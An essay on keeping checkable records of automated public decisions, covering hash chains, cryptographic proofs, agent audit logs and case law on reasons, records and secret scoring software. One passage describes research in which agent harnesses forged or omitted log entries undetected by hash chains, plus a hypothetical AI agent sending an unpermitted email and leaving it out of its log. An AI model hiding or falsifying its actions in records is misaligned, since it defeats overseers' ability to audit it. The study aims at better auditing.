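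A real hash function would not prevent this, because anyone who holds the whole chain can use a computer to recalculate it from the altered entry onwards almost instantly. So somebody else needs to hold a copy of the last fingerprint. If the agency sent "15" to the tribunal on 1 March and the chain now ends in 34, the tribunal can tell that it was rewritten, without ever storing the payslips. But the copy only protects what was already in the chain when the agency sent it. If the official had made the change before then, the tribunal would have received 34.

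### Proving a calculation without disclosing it

Agencies often want to keep their scoring rules secret because claimants might exploit them or a supplier owns the code. Kroll and colleagues propose two cryptographic tools that would let outsiders check a secret rule.

They compare the first, a commitment, to a sealed envelope. Before scoring anyone, the agency computes a short string from its rule and publishes it. The string reveals nothing about the rule. If a court later orders disclosure, the agency hands over the rule with an "opening key", and the court can confirm that the agency has not swapped the rule for one that looks better.

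The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The agency commits separately to the rule, the claimant's data and the outcome, and publishes a proof that applying the rule to the data gives that outcome. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the outcome. If the agency uses the same commitment to the rule for every claimant, the public also knows that it applied the same rule to all of them.

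In the benefit case, though, the proof would be valid and the decision would still be wrong, because the agency's rule does give 0.71 when applied to data in which one payslip appears twice. The agency can use these tools to prove that it followed the rule it had fixed in advance, but not that the data is true or that the threshold is lawful. To find the mistake, the claimant would still have to see her own data, which the agency could disclose to her without publishing it.

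An agency might also commit to gibberish or destroy the key that opens the commitment. A court would then know that the agency had misbehaved but not how, although it could assume the worst. In the visa lottery, it is hard to prove that the list of entries matches the people who applied, so an official could add an invented applicant and later give that place to a friend. Developers also have to build the method in from the start, and it requires software that behaves identically every time, which rules out many hosted language models.

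### What nobody wrote down

All these checks apply only to recorded events. Zhao and colleagues compare two situations that leave the same log to prove that a log can't rule out omissions by its own author. For example, a firm might require permission for every email its AI agent sends outside. In each of two months, the agent's log lists two emails, both with valid permission. In the first month the agent sent only those two, but in the second it also sent a third without permission and left it out of the log.

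An auditor who has only the log sees the same record in both months, so must reach the same verdict for both. The firm complied in the first month and broke its policy in the second, so either verdict would be wrong for one of them. The auditor can safely conclude only that the log is not enough to decide. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the fingerprints don't help, because both logs would pass every test. The proof assumes that a firm may omit events but never invents them. The conclusion would still hold if the firm also invented events, because that would make the firm harder to check.

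This is a bigger problem for auditors than for most claimants. To show that every decision followed the rule, an auditor needs evidence that no records are missing, whereas one authenticated exception can be enough to show that a decision broke it. The claimant needs only her own duplicated payslip. She would face the auditor's problem if she suspected that the agency had scored her three times and recorded only the highest score.

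Experiments support the proof. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied harnesses, the programs that operate AI agents and write their logs. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejected a model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had such gaps.

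Comparing a log with a second, separately kept log reveals alterations more reliably than reading one log carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, the best of three language models flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers, judging by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. In another test, a program compared the logs with separate ones kept outside the harness. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

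For the benefit agency, the tax authority could be the second source, since it has its own log of the payslips it sent. Zhao and colleagues want organisations to name a second record-keeper for every type of consequential action, which logging duties such as those in the EU's AI Act do not require. Even two logs may not show what happened. In another of their examples, the mail server lists four emails and the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by some other route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

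### Cost, privacy and how long to keep records

Processing the records can be quick. In one test by Pang and colleagues, 5,000 cases took about nine seconds. Storing them can be a heavier burden, and Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes. Redesigning a system around its records may be a greater burden than processing or storage.

In their survey, 22% of respondents said employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, often for the better. One described colleagues taking more care over customers' details. But 47% said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and some described employees as depressed or less focused.

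Staff who know that a manager will judge them by a log have a reason to shape what they record. Chappidi and colleagues warn that such staff may delay entries, describe events in a flattering way or even falsify records. Regular outside copies of a hash chain could expose bulk changes like those one respondent saw colleagues make before an audit, but not an entry that was already flattering when a clerk first wrote it. Organisations could weaken the motive by barring managers from using these records to monitor staff, as Chappidi and colleagues suggest.

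Privacy is a more serious objection. A record that lets someone replay a benefit decision contains a person's earnings and perhaps health details. Under data protection law, organisations should keep no more personal data than they need and delete it when they no longer need it. But deletion can destroy evidence. A police facial recognition system in South Wales deleted images of people it had not recognised, which protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

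Careful design can reduce the conflict. An outside body can hold a commitment without learning anything about the claimant from it. Zhao and colleagues would limit a second log to the fields a reviewer needs, and restrict who can see it and how long it is kept.

When a decision stops somebody's income, the case for a replayable record is strong. The agency already has the payslips, so keeping an unchanged copy until the appeal deadline passes intrudes little further on the person's privacy, and lodging a digital fingerprint of that copy with the tribunal costs almost nothing. A complete second log is harder to justify for minor decisions, because it creates another store of personal data that someone could leak or misuse.

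Faults discovered years later are the hardest to provide for. The agency can keep old versions of its scoring rule indefinitely, since they normally contain no personal data, but it can't keep every claimant's payslips for ever. Once it has deleted a claimant's payslips, nobody can re-run that case, even if the tribunal still has the fingerprint.

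## The right to check a score: the Houston teachers' case

The benefit claimant's adviser could check her score because the agency had kept the rule and could hand it over. A public body that buys its scores from a company may not have the rule. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered such a case in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Nine teachers and a union with more than 6,100 members had sued a school district that used scores it had bought as grounds for dismissing teachers but couldn't calculate those scores itself.

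### From test results to dismissal

Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the district appraised teachers on classroom practice, professional conduct and their students' performance. For part of that period, student performance made up half of the appraisal. Where it had enough test data, the district measured student performance with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model owned by the software company SAS.

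EVAAS compares the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The result divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is the Teacher Gain Index, which determines the teacher's rating.

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
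| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

A teacher with a raw score of −3.0 and a standard error of 1.5 has an index of −2.00 and is rated "below". If the standard error were 1.4, her index would be −2.14 and her rating would drop to "well below", although her students did no worse. The teachers' expert Jesse Rothstein, a professor at Berkeley, found that EVAAS overstated its precision and so labelled too many teachers as different from the average. He also found that teachers with few students were almost always rated in the middle band, presumably because a small class produces a large standard error, which moves the index towards zero. His findings appear in VAMboozled!'s *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, a blog post by Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, the teachers' other expert.

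In 2012 the district made poor value-added results a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, using an EVAAS cut-off of −2.00, and judged principals partly on whether the district met that target. But it removed only 20% to 25% of these teachers in each of the next few years. The union identified 12 members who had lost continuing contracts over low scores. None went through formal termination proceedings, because all resigned, retired or moved to other posts.

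### A hearing without a way to check

A teacher facing dismissal had no effective way to show that her score was wrong, even though Texas law entitled her to a hearing. She could bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present her own evidence, then argue her case before the school board's final ruling.

The district gave teachers a general description of EVAAS and a list of the students linked to them. SAS refused to show its algorithms to the teachers or the district, and the district admitted that it had never audited the scores. It also conceded that no teacher could replicate her own score.

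Rothstein had much better access. After months of negotiation, SAS let him view its program code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco, under a strict protective order. He still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each teacher's result depended on every other student in the district, and in some grades and years on every other student in the state. The district also had far too little information about the model to reproduce them. Publishing the code would not have let a teacher check a score, because the teacher would also have needed thousands of other people's test results.

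In the judge's view, teachers needed to check the accuracy of their scores, meaning only whether SAS had followed its own method with the right data and properly working software. Whether the method measured good teaching was a separate question.

### The destroyed urine samples

The teachers relied mainly on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In 1980 two air traffic controllers in Fort Worth voluntarily gave urine samples. A private laboratory reported traces of cocaine, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dismissed both controllers. By the time their lawyer asked for the samples so that someone else could test them, the laboratory had thrown them away.

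The FAA argued that the controllers could question the laboratory's methods and cross-examine its director. The appeals court thought this was far less useful than having the samples, because the director would be a hostile witness and the controllers needed to find out whether the laboratory had mixed up, damaged or wrongly tested their samples. Due process required that they have a chance to run their own tests.

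The FAA had a duty to make sure the samples survived, even though the laboratory held them, because it intended to rely on the results. The laboratory could have kept the samples for years at minimal cost. The court excluded the test results and, as there was no other credible evidence of drug use, overturned the ruling that had upheld the dismissals. It didn't declare the controllers innocent, and it left the agency to decide whether to hold new hearings. It also allowed a reasonable programme of further drug tests.

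The Houston judge agreed that *Banks* controlled the teachers' case. In his view, a description of how EVAAS works was no better than a description of how a laboratory tests urine. He thought the teachers' argument was stronger than the one in *Banks* in one respect, because drug testing was an established procedure while academics were still vigorously debating value-added models. The district objected that nobody has a constitutional right to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point", but it used scores calculated to two decimal places, and a teacher at −2.01 received a different rating from one at −1.99.

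*Banks* may not give everyone a right to a personal re-test. In the Federal Circuit's *Grimsrud v. Department of Transportation* (2018), a second independent laboratory had tested another bottle of an employee's urine and also found drugs. One of the judges wrote that due process did not entitle the employee to further testing. On that view, an independent check can be enough even if the person affected can't do one. The Houston teachers had no independent check of their scores and no way to do their own.

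### Weighing the cost of checking

Under the three-factor test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), how much checking due process requires depends partly on what the checking would cost. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a state agency concluded that he had recovered. He argued that the government owed him an evidentiary hearing before it stopped the payments, not after. The Court disagreed, even though people in his position could wait more than a year for a hearing and decision.

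The Houston judge quoted only the factor concerning the risk of error. The table applies all three to both cases.

| Factor | Eldridge's benefits | The Houston teachers' jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The private interest at stake | Income that did not depend on financial need, with full back payment if he won | A contractual right to continued employment |
| The risk of error, and the value of extra safeguards | Fairly low, because decisions rested mostly on specialists' medical reports | High, because neither the district nor the teachers could check SAS's results |
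| The government's interest, including cost | Holding a hearing for everyone who asked would be expensive | Re-running the model would be expensive, but the district could judge teachers on other evidence |

Eldridge lost, but the reasoning in his case supports the teachers' case. The Supreme Court considered his existing procedure fair partly because he or his representative had full access to the information the agency relied on. The Houston teachers had the kind of hearing Eldridge wanted, but they lacked full access to the information behind their scores.

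The factors also help identify which safeguard would have been worth paying for. Since Rothstein couldn't reproduce the scores after seeing the code, a right to inspect it would have helped an ordinary teacher little. An independent auditor with all the data could have done more. The district was already paying an estimated $500,000 a year for the scores, according to VAMboozled!, so spending some money to check them doesn't seem unreasonable. If the district had used EVAAS only to decide who should get extra training, the stakes would have been lower and the case for an expensive audit weaker.

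### When correcting one score changes the others

Correcting a score was also difficult. The district told teachers that if it found a mistake in one teacher's data, it could not recalculate her score alone. SAS would have to re-run the analysis for the entire district, the district would have to pay again, and the new results might change every other teacher's report.

A much simplified model shows why. Suppose there are three teachers, and each one's score is her students' growth minus the average for all three. The district then discovers that it recorded the growth of Carla's students as 8 instead of 5.

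| Teacher | Recorded growth | Original score | Correct growth | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Beth | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Carla | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The average falls from 5 to 4, so everyone's score changes. If the district dismissed anyone below −2, Ana would lose her job because of a mistake in Carla's data. She could check every figure about her own students and find nothing wrong. With thousands of teachers, one error would normally affect the others far less, but a hundredth of a point might be enough to save a teacher at −2.01 from dismissal. The judge called this problem "house-of-cards fragility".

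A record covering everyone whose data affected a score is more expensive to keep and more intrusive to disclose than a record of one teacher's data. Unlike a correction to the duplicated payslip, a re-run that saves one teacher may also push a colleague below the cut-off, and that colleague would want a hearing too.

A reviewer could still save Ana's job without re-running anything, by ignoring the score and judging her on other evidence, such as classroom observations. Interdependence is a bigger obstacle to correcting a score than to reversing a dismissal. But the other evidence has to be independent of the score. The Houston teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their classroom ratings with EVAAS, which the district denied. The judge thought the evidence left this in genuine dispute, but he did not resolve it, because he ruled that such a practice would not deny teachers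 equal protection even if it existed.

### What the court decided

The district had asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case in its favour without a trial. On 4 May 2017 the judge denied it on the procedural due process claim, because teachers had "no meaningful way" to make sure that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. He granted it on all the other claims.

The judge did not ban EVAAS or give final judgment for the teachers, so their victory was smaller than later accounts sometimes suggest. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes the court as ruling against the use of the software.

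The teachers also lost their claim that EVAAS was not a rational way to pursue effective teaching. The constitutional standard for rationality is very low, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that there was "pretty good evidence" of a correlation between EVAAS scores and teachers' effect on test results. The judge held that governments may use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results. He also rejected the claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and that it denied teachers equal protection. On this reasoning, a school district may use a crude measure to dismiss teachers, but it must give them a way to check that it has applied the measure correctly.

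The parties settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel to discuss teacher appraisals. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*.

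The teachers had asked the court to stop the practice, not to award damages, and the terms the union announced did not include giving anyone a job back. The district was accountable in Bovens's sense, because it had to explain itself to a court and then give up its policy. The change protected other teachers in the district, but the 12 who had already lost their contracts apparently did not get those decisions reversed.

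### Leaving the trade secrets intact

The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge accepted this but added that protecting those secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. When a public body bases high-stakes decisions on algorithms too secret to allow due process, he wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

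As *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) explains, companies usually defend secrecy because they fear that competitors would copy disclosed work without paying for it, which would reduce the incentive to invest. The Houston remedy accommodates this concern by letting SAS keep its code private, while requiring a public body that wants to use scores for dismissals to find a product that people can check. But nobody finds out whether the old scores were right, so a teacher whom the district wrongly labelled ineffective still can't prove it.

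Another federal court had already shown that disclosure can work. Idaho used a formula to set the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities, and refused to explain sudden cuts because it considered the formula a trade secret. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, the judge ordered disclosure within a couple of weeks of the lawsuit. In the final ruling, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the court found the tool constitutionally deficient and ordered the state to redesign it and test it regularly. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that the tool was relatively simple and that the government had built it itself. A publisher claimed copyright in a questionnaire that fed into the calculation, but the court ordered a plan to let people use the relevant parts in their appeals under a protective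 order. The case also revealed that the state had never tested the tool for accuracy.

### A different answer in Wisconsin

A year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to consider a score calculated by a secret method when sentencing, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when refusing him probation. The company behind COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed the factors, and Loomis argued that he therefore could not verify the score.

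The court upheld his sentence. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that went into the score, and he could argue that other information showed the score was wrong. The trial judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from treating such a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the secrecy, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, possible racial disparities and the need for continual monitoring.

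Access like Loomis's would have helped the benefit claimant, because the error in that case was in the inputs, but it would not reveal a mistake in the weights. The warnings give a judge reason to be cautious but no way to tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high.

The Houston judge described *Loomis* in a footnote as a case where the score did not determine the outcome. That distinction reconciles the two rulings but is hard to apply. The Houston district also said its score was only one factor, but the judge didn't believe this because he had seen the district's dismissal target and its policy on renewing contracts. In Wisconsin, the court accepted the trial judge's own account of how little the score had mattered. A person's right to check a score may therefore depend on finding documents that show how much weight it carried. The US Supreme Court could have addressed the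 issue but declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

It is unclear how much the Houston ruling has influenced later courts. A district court's opinion does not bind other courts, and because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling. People have continued to challenge secret scores. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), for example, a case in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the challengers alleged that parole commissioners relied on COMPAS without knowing whether it accounted for the youth of people who had offended as juveniles.

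Criminal defendants seeking access to secret software have usually lost. Cen and colleagues examined 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. These cases do not contradict the Houston ruling, because they mostly concern the admissibility of scientific evidence. They do suggest that judges are often satisfied with a general description of a method and the developer's own studies.

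A New Jersey court took a stricter view in *State v. Pickett* (2021) and ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, noting that the software's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it. The court also rejected the company's proposed conditions, which would have limited the defence's expert to handwritten notes and imposed automatic liability of $1 million. The defence could cite a code audit of a similar program, FST, which had found an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. But the auditors had seen FST's code only because an earlier court had ordered its disclosure, and most people who want to check a secret score have no comparable evidence.

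## Records and reasons in administrative law

The Houston teachers relied on the Constitution, but people who challenge a public body more often rely on ordinary administrative law. In those cases, a court starts from the grounds the body gave when it decided. If those grounds are bad, the court will usually refuse to uphold the decision on better grounds offered later. Officials therefore have a strong reason to record their grounds when they decide, but much less reason to keep the inputs and software that would let an outsider work out how they reached the result.

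### A better reason that came too late

In the leading American case, the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, bought 12,407 of its preferred shares between 1937 and 1940, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price. It still approved a plan that converted everyone else's preferred shares into stock in the new company and gave the managers only their purchase price plus 4% interest. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

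In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the US Supreme Court found that no principle established by the courts covered these purchases. The SEC also argued that its long experience justified a strict rule, because managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation. But the SEC had not relied on that experience when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that basis and sent the case back.

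Courts are less strict with Congress and lower courts. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. When a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, an appeals court upholds it, because the appeals judges could have supplied the right reason themselves. But Congress had given the SEC, not the judges, the job of deciding which reorganisations were fair, so judges who upheld the order on a policy the SEC had never adopted would be making that policy in its place.

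The SEC had to have acted on grounds that could support its order, and the record had to show those grounds, but the US Supreme Court did not require the SEC to explain itself with "artistic refinement". The managers gained little from winning, because the SEC reconsidered, gave new reasons and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in the second *SEC v. Chenery Corp* ruling (1947).

### When the record is too thin

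The SEC had written an opinion, but John Volpe, the US Secretary of Transportation, made no formal findings when he approved a highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The law allowed him to use parkland only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. When opponents sued, the government defended his decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit, and the lower courts relied on them.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the US Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to review the material that was before Volpe when he decided, because affidavits written for the lawsuit were not the whole record. Volpe had made no findings, so the trial court could question the officials involved or ask him to write some. The Supreme Court told the trial court to view any new findings critically, since they would partly be after-the-fact justification.

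That caution proved sensible. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1972), when the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that Volpe had not considered alternative routes, contrary to his testimony, and declared the approval invalid.

*Camp v. Pitts* (1973) limited what a court may do about a thin record. The federal banking regulator had refused an application to open a bank and given its reasons in a short letter. An appeals court wanted the trial judge to hear the application from scratch. The Supreme Court held that the judge should use the existing record. If the letter was too brief to review, the regulator could explain its reason more fully but could not add a new one. If the record did not support that reason, the judge should set the refusal aside and send the application back to the regulator.

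In the benefit case, an American agency that stopped payment because of a risk score could later explain how the score's scale works, but it could not switch to arguing that the claimant had failed to report a change of address.

### Nine months late

The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) that the rule is still in force. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended the DACA programme. It had given temporary protection from removal, and eligibility for work permits and other benefits, to some 700,000 people who came to the United States as children. The only reason Duke gave was that the programme was unlawful. After a court invited a fuller explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and added that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were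 policy reasons to end it.

The Court refused to consider the added reasons. It said that an agency whose explanation falls short can either elaborate on the reasons it had at the time or make a new decision for any reasons it likes, following the procedure for new decisions. Nielsen had chosen to elaborate, so she was limited to Duke's reasons.

Justice Kavanaugh argued in a partial dissent that the rule should apply to reasons that lawyers invent in court, not to reasons given by the responsible official. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". If an agency can keep changing its reasons, its opponents have to keep revising their arguments and may suspect that it adopted the latest reason to win the case. A new decision also gives the public a chance to respond to the new reasons.

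Duke's own explanation then failed because, even if the benefits were unlawful, she could have kept the protection from removal without them, and she had not considered doing so. She had also ignored how much people had come to rely on the programme. All parties agreed that the department could end it by a proper process. The challengers therefore won time, which helped people who could keep their status in the meantime. When a claimant's payments have already stopped, the extra time helps only if the court also sets aside the decision to stop them.

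### The European file

The EU treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right for people to see the file on their own case. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Michel v Parliament* (1981) that an institution can't make up for missing reasons by giving them during the lawsuit. Article 41 applies to the EU's own institutions, but national authorities must also respect the rights of the defence when they apply EU law.

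Officials also owe a duty of care, which means they must examine all the relevant information. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the European Commission had refused to exempt a university's imported electron microscope from customs duty. The Commission had relied on a group of experts whose advice it always followed in such cases. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, partly because the group lacked the necessary technical knowledge. The same objection would presumably apply if the Commission had always followed software that was not fit for the task.

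The law professor Herwig Hofmann argues in Verfassungsblog's *Rethinking the Notion of the File* (2025) that automation is making the right to see the file less useful. A file used to be a set of documents. An automated system may search several databases, link some of what it finds and discard the rest, all without leaving a record. He would redefine the file as all information the system used or that could have affected the result, together with its sources and the steps that combined it, in a form people can read. He doubts that general explanations of a system's design will help much, because they reveal less about individual decisions as the software becomes more complex.

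Such a file would have shown the claimant both payslip entries. Of the approaches in this section, Hofmann's comes closest to requiring a record from which outsiders could reconstruct a decision. But he is proposing how to interpret an existing right, not describing a settled rule, and he does not ask authorities to preserve software so that somebody can rerun it.

### What an English official must find out

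English law requires reasons less often. In *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales explains that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. A statute may require them, as may fairness in some circumstances, and courts usually require them for decisions that resemble a judge's.

English courts are also somewhat more flexible about late reasons. They resist new reasons that an official produces after a challenge, but they sometimes accept supplementary ones, or refuse a remedy because adequate reasons arrived before the hearing. Sales thinks courts should in principle be readier to do this for automated systems, since giving reasons on the spot might slow the software down. This argument is not very persuasive, because he also says that programmers can build a good audit trail into such systems, and saving a score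 and its inputs takes a computer almost no time. He adds that courts should be especially careful when the responsible official can't explain the result.

Another English doctrine, from the *Tameside* case (1976), concerns what officials must find out before they decide. A newly elected council had decided to keep its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not established whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

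*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) applies this duty to officials who act on a system's recommendation. The special safeguards in the UK's 2025 Act protect people only when no human is meaningfully involved, so they don't cover decisions in which an official considers the software's advice and then signs. Huq argues that the more an official relies on a system, the more the official needs to know about its suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case. An official asked to stop a benefit because of a 0.71 score might need to know whether anyone has tested the software on people with several employers, and how often it is wrong about them.

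This duty is weaker than it sounds. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of King Richard III, the court held that the choice of inquiries belongs mainly to the public body. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information to decide. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is adequate, because information about a system's reliability can become so central that deciding without it is irrational. An agency with one mediocre test report would probably still meet the standard.

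The duty could nevertheless expose an agency that had done no testing. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the lack of an adequate assessment of how two AI tools affect the quality of asylum decisions, and finds the safeguards against inaccurate information inadequate. It was published by a campaign group and is not a court ruling, but it identifies the kind of omission that Huq's argument is about.

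An official's signature can't substitute for these inquiries. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that they must have the permission, power and time to act on it. The people affected also need to know there is something to question, but the committee reports in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

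### Canada and Australia

The Supreme Court of Canada made reasons the starting point of judicial review in *Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for children of foreign governments' employees. The Court found her decision unreasonable because she had not justified her new and broader reading of that exception.

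Under *Vavilov*, a decision must follow from a coherent chain of reasoning and fit the facts and the law, and the justification must be stronger when more is at stake for the person affected. Judges may read the reasons together with the record, but they may not replace a flawed reason with a better one of their own. If an official had no duty to give reasons and gave none, and the record doesn't reveal any, the judge looks mainly at whether the outcome was reasonable. An automated decision that came with no reasons could therefore be upheld if the result looked acceptable.

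Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, partly fills this gap for federal departments. Before using a system, a department must rate its likely impact on a four-level scale. The department must also keep a record of the system's decisions and give people a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached them. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. But the directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments, so a person probably can't win a case just by showing that a department ignored it.

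In Australia, people who can challenge a federal decision under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 can usually demand a written statement of reasons. The statement must set out the findings on important questions of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. This would be more useful to the benefit claimant than an American-style statement of grounds, because the agency would have to identify the evidence for its finding about her income.

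But the right depends on there being a decision. In *Pintarich*, the 2018 tax case, an official entered figures into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to say a taxpayer could clear his debt, including interest, by paying a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office later told him that he still owed interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the office that no one had decided to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation.

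If a court applied the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* to a fully automated refusal, the person affected might have no decision to challenge and no right to reasons. Parliament can prevent this, as it has in Australian social security law, which treats a decision by an authorised computer program as the responsible official's own. The risk therefore arises mainly where legislation has no such provision.

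### Three ways to stop a benefit

These doctrines work best when software applies a fixed rule. Suppose an agency stops a benefit when monthly income exceeds £1,500, and its letter gives the claimant's recorded income as £1,900. She can see from her payslips that this figure is too high. The agency has stated its grounds, and because the rule is simple, those grounds are nearly enough to reconstruct the decision. The legal difficulty is more likely to be that the agency had discretion. Sales warns that an official with discretion who lets software apply a rule without exceptions may be acting unlawfully.

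A learned score is harder to challenge. The claimant's letter with the 0.71 score gave the agency's true ground on time. This meets *Chenery*'s timing requirement, so the agency can defend that ground in court, but the claimant still has nothing to check.

A court can still ask whether the score was a sensible basis for the decision. American agencies must show a rational connection between the facts and their choice, so this agency would need evidence that high scorers are often ineligible. Sales proposes that English judges ask whether the official considered how relevant the inputs were, how accurate the system was in live use, what it left out and how uncertain its predictions were. These questions concern the system in general, so good answers to them would not rule out an error in an individual case, such as counting a claimant's payslip twice.

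Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to Combat the Code*, asks whether source code and training data could satisfy a duty to give reasons. They would be poor reasons because the claimant would still need her own inputs to find the error, and she could not learn from the code why the agency may lawfully stop payment at 0.70.

The most troublesome case is a letter that a language model drafts after other software has decided the outcome. Suppose the scoring software stops a claimant's payment. A language model then receives the outcome and her file, with instructions to write reasons for stopping payment. Five seconds later it produces a clear letter that cites the regulations and her recorded income. The agency sends the decision and the letter together.

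The letter is an after-the-fact justification, like Nielsen's memorandum, but it arrives with the decision instead of nine months later. A judge who only compared dates would treat it as the agency's reasoning at the time. To discover that it wasn't, the judge would need to see the instruction and a record of when the two programs ran, and an agency could easily fail to keep either. Courts can act on such evidence when they have it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

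None of these legal systems generally requires an agency to keep a decision in a form that an outsider could run again. American courts presume that the record an agency files is complete unless a challenger gives them reason to doubt it. In England, according to Sales, claimants don't ordinarily get disclosure of documents in judicial review. The court relies instead on the public body's duty to explain all the relevant facts, known as the duty of candour. This duty doesn't help if the officials don't know why the software produced its result.

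Sales expects courts to need more technical documents and expert witnesses, and perhaps to let experts see commercially sensitive code in confidence. This would be expensive and hard to fit within the short time limits for judicial review. He also raises the unanswered question of whether a claimant would have to prove that the whole system was flawed. The benefit claimant couldn't prove that, because the scoring rule itself worked as its designers intended.

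### Who should write the reasons

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that in many cases a person should have to write the reasons for a decision. His main example is a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to use a Google AI system in benefit appeals. The system would read hearing transcripts and evidence and draft a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The agency expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

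Five minutes leaves little time to check a transcript. A mistake the referee missed could also be hard to correct, because the court that hears the next appeal can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. But Pasquale would object even if the drafts were accurate. He thinks a ruling should come from someone who has engaged with the case and can understand what losing would mean for the claimant.

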